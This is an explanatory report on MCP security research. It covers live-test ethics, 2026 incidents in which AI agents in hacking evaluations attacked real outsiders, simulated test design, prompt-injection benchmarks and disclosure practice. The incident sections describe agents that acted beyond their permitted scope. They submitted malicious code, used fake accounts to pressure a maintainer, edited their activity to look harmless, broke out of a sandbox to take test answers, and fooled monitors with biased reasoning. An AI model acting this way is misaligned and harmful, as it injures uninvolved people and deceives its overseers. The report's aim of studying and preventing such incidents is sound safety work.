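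GitGuardian needed to show that a build could read files outside its folder, and the file list did that. The next steps are harder to judge. Without using the credential, the researchers wouldn't have known that it controlled thousands of servers, which was the most important part of the finding. But if they had reported the file, Smithery could have looked up the credential's permissions in minutes. Recording traffic added almost nothing, because whoever controls a server can read what it receives. To demonstrate this, the researchers could have used their own server and a fake key.

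OX Security found the Letta flaw in published code, so it could have run the command on its own installation. A live service may have extra protection, though. OX's advisory on the AI design tool Jaaz, for example, lists a flaw that affected all versions of the software but not the official platform. Only a test of the live service, or an answer from its operator, could show whether it was vulnerable. OX could have asked each operator first and run a command only with permission. Demonstrations on six platforms with paying customers were better publicity than demonstrations on six private installations would have been, but they didn't reveal a different programming mistake.

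The researchers had to submit something to the marketplaces to test them, because a written policy doesn't show how reviewers behave. But they could have told someone senior at each marketplace in advance and withdrawn the listing once it was approved, instead of leaving it where users could install it.

One argument for going further than a finding strictly needs is that companies receive many reports of flaws that turn out to be harmless, and a complete demonstration is harder to dismiss. Smithery replied on the day it received one. But nobody tried sending only the file list first, so Smithery might have replied just as quickly to that. Several companies rejected OX Security's reports because they said their products were working as intended, and another demonstration would hardly have changed their minds. The argument is strongest when an owner has already dismissed a report with more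 limited evidence, but none of the accounts describes such a refusal before the most invasive step.

The table compares the four studies. "None mentioned" refers to permission from the systems' owners.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla | GitGuardian | OX Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main finding | 40.55% of servers had no authentication; all 119 tested logins had weaknesses | 68 confirmed flaws | One credential controlled over 3,000 applications | Commands ran on six platforms; nine marketplaces accepted a test server |
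| Permission | None mentioned; own accounts for login tests | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned; own account at Letta |
| Other people's data | Some information from one customer database | Extra database rows, which Padilla reports not reading | Smithery's files and credential; a client's key of unknown ownership | Not described |
| Changes to live systems | New application registrations | Unknown effects of tool calls | A recording program on a hosted server | Commands on production machines; public listings |
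| Stopping point | Before taking over another person's account | After confirming a flaw; no overload tests | After capturing a key | After running commands; a harmless listing |
| Step the finding needed | Opening connections and registering test applications | Harmless calls for the login figures; a private copy for many flaws | Listing files outside the build folder | A private installation; a submission to each marketplace |
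| Step that mainly made it more striking | Establishing the size of the exposed database | Requesting a cloud machine's credentials | Recording traffic | Running commands on services with paying customers |

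## What happens when AI agents in a test reach real services?

In the four live studies, people decided which services to test. An AI agent can also make that choice, and in 2026 several agents attacked companies and people who were not part of the tests. Most of these tests measured how well new models can hack. Such tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

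The testers mention tool calls and, in one case, a tool for fetching web pages, but they don't say whether the agents used MCP, so the incidents may not have involved it. They are still relevant because MCP can give an agent the same kind of access, and because a researcher may use an agent to test an MCP server.

### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two practice networks, 122 times in total. According to its *Incident Report* of 4 August, AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

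Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%).

According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the most serious run began when Mythos 5 searched the web for terms from the exercise and wrongly connected an unrelated open-source project with it. The agent submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted prompt injections for other AI coding tools and sent files to real people.

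iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents in the test could use them. AISI found that later agents reused accounts left behind this way.

The maintainer's experience resembled that of the maintainers in the Linux patch study. But AISI had not planned this experiment, so nobody had considered the maintainer's interests beforehand. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although the maintainer lost time.

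On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July and gone unnoticed for about three days.

### Internet access by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's prompts stated that the agent was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access, with these results:

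- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of customer or business data from a live database. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the code registry PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent stole and used.
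- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems in January after failing to abort its task. Anthropic's first search had missed the records of it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Automated tools did most of that work, and an automated search had already missed one case.

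Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 21 July. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach that month had noticed the intrusion, and the victims of the January attack waited at least six months for a warning. Outsiders may therefore depend on the tester to check its own records.

OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular. OpenAI's models also got internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*.

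### A break-out, and some ordinary websites

In OpenAI's first incident, the models broke out of a test that gave them no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and took the answers from its production database. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

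Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Willison's timeline. OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious cases, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around token or fee requirements for accessing data. It also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the impact minimal, but these cases may be the most relevant to MCP because agents routinely fetch pages and submit forms.

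The testers responded as follows:

| | AISI | Anthropic's hacking exercises | Anthropic's website cases | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders affected | A maintainer, other GitHub users and some organisations | Three organisations in the first report, owners of systems that ran the package, and the victims of the January attack | Website owners, including government agencies | Hugging Face and the owners of four accounts elsewhere |
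| Discovery | Alert about unusual traffic | Searches of old transcripts | Anthropic's review of its tests and internal use | Both companies noticed unusual activity |
| Notification | GitHub before 4 August; affected users and other parties | Irregular and the first three organisations from 27 July, though one was hard to reach; all known victims by 9 September | The White House and each agency by 9 October | Hugging Face before 21 July; the maker of the flawed software; other account owners |
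| Changes | Staff must justify internet access; monitoring during runs; checks that tasks are solvable | Automatic blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | No live web access in internal evaluations | Stricter network controls and more monitoring |

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports the change to Anthropic's web access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents.

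### Was the test at fault, or the model?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs an agent, and alignment means that a model reliably acts as intended. There was good evidence for this view, because Anthropic had given the models false information about internet access and had not specified which systems were off limits, and the exercise required them to attack something.

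AISI found faults in its own test too. Some prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people.

But agents misbehaved even in some runs where AISI had given them everything they needed for the intended solution. During the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

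Anthropic revised its explanation in September. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now also blamed the model's biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to suit its plan) and its recklessness in pursuing the task.

The revision is based partly on resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the original transcript, change some of the evidence and observe whether the model acts differently. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual tool results without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model could apparently understand the evidence but interpreted it differently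 while pursuing the task.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment for AISI. They summarised the original run up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code, and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either asked the model about the attack or let it continue in a simulation.

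After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%).

This result supports both explanations. A clear prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so better instructions might have prevented the original one. But test designers can't rely on instructions if a model violates them in 12% of runs. That percentage is uncertain because the sample was small and the prohibition appeared in the summary, which may influence a model less than a user's prompt would.

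Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The models considered the possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model.

Newer models seem to do better. In Anthropic's simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this happened with Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their experiment. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. A model that correctly states that nobody in the test is real may also attack for that reason,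 so even a high attack rate is hard to translate into real-world risk.

Biased reasoning can also mislead monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. One that Anthropic tested would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that the environment was simulated. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours.

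I think both explanations are right. AISI had a reason to blame the model and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, but each conceded the less convenient point. Either an isolated network or a more careful model would have prevented the incidents at AISI and Anthropic. But isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models found a way out of a network that was supposed to contain them.

### Cathedral's agents in Anthropic's systems

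In October 2026 Anthropic was itself the target, when researchers from Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to the US government and companies, used AI agents to enter its business systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, gives both companies' accounts.

Cathedral ran the agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The agents found flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration. Through that software, Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal Slack messages about advanced models.

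Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. They saw some business contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix.

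The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and how Cathedral behaved:

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced companies, and others should take this as a warning | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
| Conduct | It followed good research practice and kept access to data to an absolute minimum | Cathedral didn't fully follow the programme's rules or accurately disclose everything it had done |

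Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though many companies struggle with this. His opinion doesn't settle whether the researchers followed the rules.

The headline of *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) uses Cathedral's figure for the speed of the attack. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software without success. Both statements can be true if the 12 hours began when Cathedral turned to the outside software.

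That change of target also raises the question of consent, since Anthropic can't give permission on a vendor's behalf. If the vendor stores other customers' data on the same system, a test could expose companies that have no connection to Anthropic or Cathedral.

### Which rules apply to agents in a bug bounty programme?

The public accounts don't settle which of Anthropic's rules Cathedral allegedly broke. A programme's limits generally apply to the researcher, whether they type each request themselves or have an agent do it. HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research covers tests of AI systems, which is different from using AI to test an ordinary website.

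Many programmes also restrict automated scanners, which can overload a service and produce false reports. These restrictions are useful for agents too, but a traffic limit won't stop an agent from sending a few requests to the wrong company.

More specific rules exist for organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to commit to several practices, and bug bounty researchers could adopt some of these voluntarily:

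| Practice for evaluators | Use in a bug bounty test |
|---|---|
| Run the agent without internet access by default | Impossible for a live target, but the researcher can block every address outside the programme's scope |
| State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt | Easy to adopt |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Usually impossible, because nobody knows whether there is a flaw to find |
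| Monitor the agent live and end the run if it leaves the scope | Possible, but someone has to be available to respond |

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If such a claim is false, as it was in Anthropic's own tests, the agent has no instruction to follow.

The third practice exposes a problem with bug bounties. AISI and Anthropic both believe that impossible tasks push agents beyond their permitted scope, and finding flaws in a well-protected system may be impossible. Cathedral turned to outside software after failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It isn't clear whether a person or an agent made that decision, but an agent with the same goal and no firm limits could easily do the same.

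### Who is responsible for the agent's choice of target?

An agent can't compensate its victims, and the US appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated Perplexity's agent as a tool. People and organisations therefore have to take responsibility for what an agent does. Gan, a commentator quoted by Chan in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, argues that nobody should be surprised when an agent given only a goal exceeds its intended scope.

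The organisation that starts a test usually has the most control, because it decides which networks and accounts the agent can reach. It should be mainly responsible for where the agent goes, even if it never chose the victim. AISI largely accepts this, and admits that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

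A model's developer usually knows more about its habits than outside testers do. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier reports on its models, although its pre-release tests had not shown how severe they could be. A developer that lets others test a model without its usual filters should warn them about such habits, and is partly to blame if it doesn't.

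It can also be unclear which company is responsible for a safeguard. A person familiar with the tests told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side could then assume that the other had checked the internet connection. Anthropic now approaches the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good rule for every company involved because it makes a missed check less likely, even if some checks are done twice.

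Testers can be negligent even if they didn't intend these attacks, although their lack of intent matters for criminal liability. AISI wrote that it had previously been unclear whether a model with alignment training needed an instruction not to deceive outsiders. That uncertainty was a reasonable excuse in early July 2026, before the first of these disclosures, but later testers can't rely on it. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju made a similar point about companies whose agents break into other systems.

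The same reasoning applies to research on MCP. A researcher studying prompt injection tries to make an agent misbehave, and every connected server gives the agent another way to affect people. If the researcher leaves a real email account connected, the agent may write to a stranger. The researcher can't know who that will be, but can foresee the risk and disconnect the account before the test.

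## How can MCP risks be studied without touching other people's services?

Disconnecting an agent from real accounts protects third parties but limits what a test can show. Researchers have several options, from reading a server's published code to testing a live service at its owner's request. More contact with live systems usually gives better evidence about how they behave in use and requires permission from more people.

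| Setting | What it can answer | What it misses | Permission still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code and tool descriptions | Whether a flaw is plausible | The live server's settings, and what a model would do | Usually none |
| A private copy of an open-source server | Whether the flaw works in that version | How a particular operator has configured and protected the server | The software licence; also the outside service's permission if the copy forwards requests |
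| Simulated services with invented data | Whether an agent follows planted text, and how often | The real services' own filters and quirks | The model provider's, if it hosts the model |
| The researcher's own accounts on a real service | Whether planted text survives the service's processing | Mix-ups between customers, and functions the account can't use | The provider's, through its terms or in writing |
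| A provider's test environment | How the provider's software responds | Differences from the production system | The provider's rules for that environment |
| A commissioned test | Whether the live system is vulnerable | Anything outside the agreed systems and dates | Written permission from the client and from every other owner the test reaches |

### What descriptions, code and copies reveal

A tool's description can be enough to suggest a flaw. If a tool returns the comments on an issue, strangers' text almost certainly reaches the model. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess 177 tools from 20 widely used servers in this way, given only the tools' names, descriptions and input fields. It flagged 143 tools as open to prompt injection, including 94 of the 95 that the researchers confirmed as vulnerable through their own tests.

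The system flagged 143 tools, four fifths of the total, so its 98.9% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds. Choosing 143 tools at random would have included about 77 of the 95. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system found all 95 but flagged 164 tools. Nobody knows how many of the other flags were false alarms, since the researchers couldn't test every tool safely. They counted a tool as vulnerable if a stranger's instructions could reach the model intact, whether or not a model would obey them.

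Human reviewers then checked the attack scenarios predicted for the 143 flagged tools. They found 85% plausible from the descriptions alone, but only 73% after reading the code. Many tools summarised the outside text or reduced it to an identifier or a count, which the descriptions hadn't made clear. When the researchers ran the tools for the remaining 105 scenarios, outside data reached the tool's output in 96.

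Researchers can't always get a server's code. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official registry (16%) listed a remote address but no code or package, so outsiders can't inspect these servers or run a copy. The registry doesn't include their tool descriptions either, so a researcher has to find them in the documentation or request them from the live server, as any client would.

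A researcher can crash a private copy of a server or delete its data without harming anyone, but the copy can't show whether a particular operator has switched on a login or put their server behind a firewall. Researchers can also practise on servers built for this purpose, such as the labs in PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a free training topic from a company that sells web-testing software. These servers are useful for learning a method or checking a scanner, but they can't show how common a flaw is.

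### Tests on a real service

Researchers can use their own accounts to test whether a real service removes or alters planted text, which a simulation can't show. Zhang and colleagues limited the risk by testing this separately from the prompt injection itself. They put a harmless marker in an issue, message or page that they controlled, called the tool to see whether it returned the marker, and then removed the marker. They inserted the injection text only in their local copy of the server, so no outside service stored it.

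The team left out tools if a test would have published something, deleted data irreversibly or affected resources they didn't control. Some functions were also unavailable to their accounts. For example, Slack offers user groups only in paid workspaces and restricts who can edit them. These exclusions protected other people, but they also meant that the team often couldn't test the most consequential tools.

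A researcher who owns the account and all the data in it is still bound by the provider's terms. The team's ethics section discusses the risk to other users but not those terms. A harmless marker is unlikely to bother a provider, but a ban on security testing could still apply to it. The terms also apply to what an agent does with an account. GitHub confirmed that agents in AISI's July test had violated its terms.

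Some providers offer developers a separate test environment with fictional customer data. Using it removes most of the risk to real people, but permission to build an application there doesn't necessarily include permission to attack the environment. It may also run different code or have weaker defences than the production system, so a flaw found there doesn't prove that real customers are exposed, though it is a reason to ask the provider.

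A commissioned test gives the best evidence about a live system. The agreement should list the systems, accounts, dates and permitted actions, and name someone at the commissioning company who can stop the test at any time. If another company owns part of the system, such as the search service behind a server, and refuses permission, the testers can simulate that part.

### How two simulated benchmarks work

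A benchmark runs the same tests on several systems so that researchers can compare them. *MCPSecBench* tests complete products, while COPEX, the newer benchmark by Birhan and colleagues, keeps the surrounding software fixed and changes only the model.

| | *MCPSecBench* | Birhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | Claude Desktop, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and Cursor | Nine models |
| Simulated environment | Five servers, deliberately flawed clients and attacks on the connection | 16 servers with 75 tools |
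| Attacks | 17 types, with 15 attempts each per product | 25 types, with five scenarios each and three runs per scenario |
| What counts as success | The system breaks one of the benchmark's security rules | Logs show a specified event (10 types), or a language model judges that the attack met its goal (15 types) |
| Other outcomes | Refusals and technical errors, counted separately | All count as failed attacks, including 25 runs that ended in a provider error |

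A file for each COPEX scenario specifies the user's task, the servers, the attack and the test for success. The tasks come from settings such as finance, healthcare and software releases. A program starts the servers, lets the agent work for up to ten turns and records every tool call and response. The researchers wrote the first scenario for each type of attack, had a language model draft the other four, and then revised and ran them all. Fees for the seven hosted models came to $59.75.

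The records matter because an agent's account of what it did can be wrong. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore treats the logged messages, not the agent's report, as the truth. In *When the Manual Lies*, scripts collect logs and changes to dummy files, and people then check whether the attack worked.

When logs can't show whether an attack succeeded, the measured success rate can depend on the judge. Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks from the logs and again with a language model, and got success rates of 76.7% and 83.3%. When they had a second model judge the main benchmark's trials, its verdicts matched the first model's in 84.2% of cases. A difference of a few percentage points between two tested models is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

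### What the benchmark scores can't show

A low attack success rate can result from technical errors rather than a system's resistance. In *MCPSecBench*, none of the 15 attempts at prompt injection through outside content succeeded against OpenAI's platform, but the platform never refused one. By the benchmark's definitions, all 15 must have ended in technical errors. A working version of the attack might have succeeded every time.

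Averages can also mislead. On Claude Desktop, the average success rate of three client-side attacks falls from 33.3% to 0% with a defence called MCIP, but only because the average counts an untested attack as zero. That attack had always succeeded without MCIP, and the researchers did not repeat it because they considered MCIP inapplicable. The two attacks they did repeat with MCIP had never succeeded without it.

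High success rates require similar care in interpretation. The "vulnerable client" attack succeeded every time on all three platforms, but the benchmark supplies a client with a known flaw. The result shows that the flaw is dangerous for anyone who installs that client, not that Claude Desktop or Cursor contains it.

Benchmarks may use the same name for different attacks. "Tool poisoning" succeeded in every attempt in *MCPSecBench* but in only 26.7% of trials in COPEX. The two benchmarks tested different models, and COPEX uses the term more narrowly than usual, to mean fabricated results of security checks.

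Neither benchmark shows how many deployed systems an attacker could compromise. Birhan and colleagues point out that their rates apply after an attack has reached the system, while real risk also depends on how often attackers get that far and what resources they need to do so. A company may also run a filter or connect a badly written server that the simulation doesn't include. Benchmarks are better suited to comparing models or defences under known conditions and finding weaknesses worth checking elsewhere.

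### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Simulations are less useful if a model notices that it is in one and becomes more careful, and there is some evidence that this happens. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and checked their reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash voiced this suspicion, 24% of its runs were unsafe, compared with 39% when it did not. Two other open-weight models showed the same tendency.

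This doesn't prove that the suspicion made the models safer, because they may have voiced it more often in tasks where the danger was obvious. In one run, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulation where the right answer might be to refuse. It then guessed that the test called for pouring the liquid, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But it also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

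The bias can also go the other way, when a model attacks because it believes nobody in the test is real. So a researcher can't correct a benchmark by adding a few percentage points to its attack rate.

More realistic simulations should reduce the problem. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) filters tool outputs with a language model that scores whether they look genuine or simulated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test transcripts with records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work, so that researchers can see whether the task or the environment reveals that it is a test. An environment emptied of every identifying detail can itself look like a test, as AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* points out.

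The objection is serious for studies of a model's choices but hardly affects studies of server code, because a path traversal flaw works the same way whether or not a model detects a test. Testing on other people's live services wouldn't reliably solve the problem, since a model may recognise the planted text there too.

### Planning a test with a calendar, an issue tracker and a web search

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an agent connected to these three services can be led to leak data. The agent can receive a stranger's text through each service, in an invitation, a public issue or a web page. It can also send data out through each one, by inviting an outsider, posting a public comment or putting a private fact in a search query. The researcher could invent a company and define a leak as private information reaching any place that someone outside the company could read.

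This question doesn't require any of the real services:

| Component | What to use | Written permission | Invented data | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application | The real application with a new profile, on an isolated machine | From its maker, if the terms restrict such tests | A made-up employee | It loads a real account |
| Model | A hosted model, or one that runs on the researcher's computer | From the provider of a hosted model, unless its policy clearly allows the test | No real data in anything the model reads | The provider objects or restricts the account |
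| Calendar | A simulated server that records invitations without sending them | None | Appointments between made-up people | A real person's address appears |
| Issue tracker | A private installation of an open-source tracker, with email switched off | None | A public project and a private one | It contacts an outside service |
| Web search | A fixed set of pages that the researcher has written | None | Made-up companies and articles | A query leaves the test network |
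| Recipient of leaked data | A program on the test network that records what the agent sends | From the network's owner, such as a university | Made-up outsiders | Anything reaches an address that isn't on the approved list |

A hosted model is the only outside service left in this plan. The request to its provider should include the account, the dates, the approximate number of runs, the kind of behaviour under test and a statement that all the data is invented. If the provider refuses or doesn't answer, the researcher can use a model that runs locally, but the result will then apply only to that model.

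*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used invented credentials in place of private data and searched the agents' tool calls for them. The calendar and tracker could hold similar markers, each with a different value, so that researchers can tell from the logs where a leak began. Email addresses can use example.com, a domain reserved for examples. Any planted instruction should be to send only these markers, and only to the recording program. The agent would then have nothing valuable to send if the network block failed.

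Exact matching misses information that an agent encodes or paraphrases. Li and colleagues had a language model review 150 runs in which their software had found no leak, and the model flagged 8% as disclosing something sensitive. The researcher should therefore also read a sample of the runs that appear clean.

**Comparison runs.** Agents sometimes leak data without any attacker, so researchers need to run every task both with and without planted text. In the same study, GPT-5.4 copied credentials where they didn't belong in 13.5% of the runs whose task didn't require it, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 41.3%, though most of these copies stayed within the simulated workplace. If an agent leaks in 20% of runs with the text and 14% without it, the text accounts for about 6 percentage points. Resetting all the services before each run, as Li and colleagues did, prevents an earlier leak from affecting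 a later result.

A test that uses invented data, such as fake calendars, can still expose real information if the test machine contains any. In an experiment by AISI, an agent in a sandbox worked out the institute's name from network settings and an employee's full name from a username. It also obtained a list of over a thousand internal model names with a single request. Researchers should use a neutral username and a new API key with a low spending limit, and keep other projects off the machine.

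Before the first run, the researcher should confirm that the network block works by trying to reach their own outside server from the test machine. They can then put a harmless marker in each simulated service to check whether its text reaches the model. They should add the planted instructions only after both checks. If a marker from the calendar never reaches the model, for instance, there is no reason to test injections there.

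### When should the test stop?

The researcher should write down the stopping rules in advance, because an interesting result makes it tempting to continue. Someone has to watch the runs live and be able to disconnect the machine. Some events should end all runs immediately:

- The agent tries to reach an address that isn't on the approved list, even if the block holds.
- Real personal data or a working credential appears anywhere in the test.
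- The agent creates an account or contacts a person outside the test.
- The monitoring or logging fails.
- The model provider, the network's owner or anyone else affected asks the researcher to stop.

After such an event, the researcher should save the logs, then find and fix the cause before any further run. If the agent has reached someone else's system, the researcher should leave it to the system's owner to check what happened, since returning would be another unauthorised visit.

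The planned end depends on the question. To show that a leak is possible, one confirmed leak and a few successful repetitions are enough. Estimating how often it happens requires a fixed number of runs, chosen beforehand. If there are no leaks in n independent runs, the highest leak rate p that remains reasonably compatible with this result follows from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 300 runs, about 1%. These limits apply only to the tested tasks and texts, so a researcher may learn more from a few varied tasks than from hundreds of repetitions of one.

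The simulation can't show whether the real calendar service filters suspicious invitations. If that matters, the researcher can ask the company for written permission to send harmless markers between two of the researcher's own accounts. The tracker and the web search can remain simulated, because this question doesn't depend on them. If the company refuses, the researcher can still publish the simulated result and state that the real calendar's filters remain untested.

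## Who should be told about a flaw, and when should it be published?

Even a test on a private copy can reveal a flaw that puts other people at risk, because they run the same code. The usual response is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to someone who can fix it, waits until it is fixed or an agreed period has passed, and then publishes. That way, users can install the fix before most attackers learn of the flaw.

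GitHub, where many MCP projects keep their code, offers two ways to report a flaw to a project's maintainers. A researcher can write to the contact in the project's security policy, and the maintainers then draft an advisory (a notice about the flaw) if necessary. The researcher can instead propose a draft advisory to the maintainers through a private channel.

Both ways assume that the researcher knows whose flaw it is. In the GitHub attack of May 2025, the server passed on a stranger's text, the host let users skip the approval step, and the model followed the instructions in the text. Changing any of the three might have stopped the attack, so each company could reasonably say that another was responsible. Most of the organisations that received Shaikh and Montaruli's reports on tool poisoning said the same.

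### Who can fix it, and who can warn users?

A researcher can often narrow down the cause by replacing one component at a time in a private setup. If an attack works in three different hosts but fails with a different server, the server's author is the best first contact. However, the person who can fix a flaw often doesn't know who is using the software:

| Where the flaw is | Who can fix it | Who can reach the users |
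|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider, though retraining takes time | The provider and the host makers |
| Host | Its maker | Its maker |
| Software development kit | The kit's maintainers, then every developer who used the kit | Mostly those developers |
| Published server code | The author, then everyone who runs a copy | The author, package registries and marketplaces |
| Remote server | The operator, for all users at once | The operator, if users have accounts |
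| Service behind the server | The service's provider | The provider and the server's operator |

The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes an example of the third row. A malicious server could redirect the login exchange of an application built with the SDK. The maintainers fixed this in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but an application stays vulnerable until its developer upgrades to one of them. The application's users have probably never heard of the SDK, so the developer has to warn them.

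Some warnings also fail to reach developers. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, reports on two advisories for Laravel, a framework for building websites, one about an SSRF flaw and the other about a problem with OAuth redirects. Neither had a CVE number when Barnes wrote, so a scanner that searches by CVE number might have missed both.

It makes sense to first tell whoever can stop the attack for the most people with one change, along with anyone who can protect users in the meantime. Everyone else can wait until a fix is ready, because each additional person told makes a leak more likely.

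### How the MCP project handles reports

Under the Model Context Protocol security policy, researchers report flaws in the specification or the official kits privately, through GitHub, and never in a public issue. When maintainers receive a report about one kit, they check whether the others have the same flaw. They then try to release all the fixes together, because attackers could use an advisory for the Python kit to find the same flaw in the TypeScript kit. If the flaw is in the specification itself, they consult its maintainers.

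The policy excludes some behaviour that the project considers intentional. A local server already runs code on the user's machine, so the project doesn't count it as a vulnerability if a malicious server only crashes or blocks the client. A report of a crash or block is still in scope if an attacker can reach the same code over a network. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it told OX Security that the way local servers start was expected behaviour.

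The project's reference servers, which are examples for developers, have no private channel of this kind. Anthropic accepted reports about them through its disclosure programme under an earlier policy. The later Model Context Protocol policy makes the repository ineligible for vulnerability reports and rules out reporting flaws in public issues. People did so anyway, and *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) cites three such issues about SSRF in a reference server that fetches web pages. Flaws in these servers can spread because developers copy examples, even if it is fair to call the servers teaching material.

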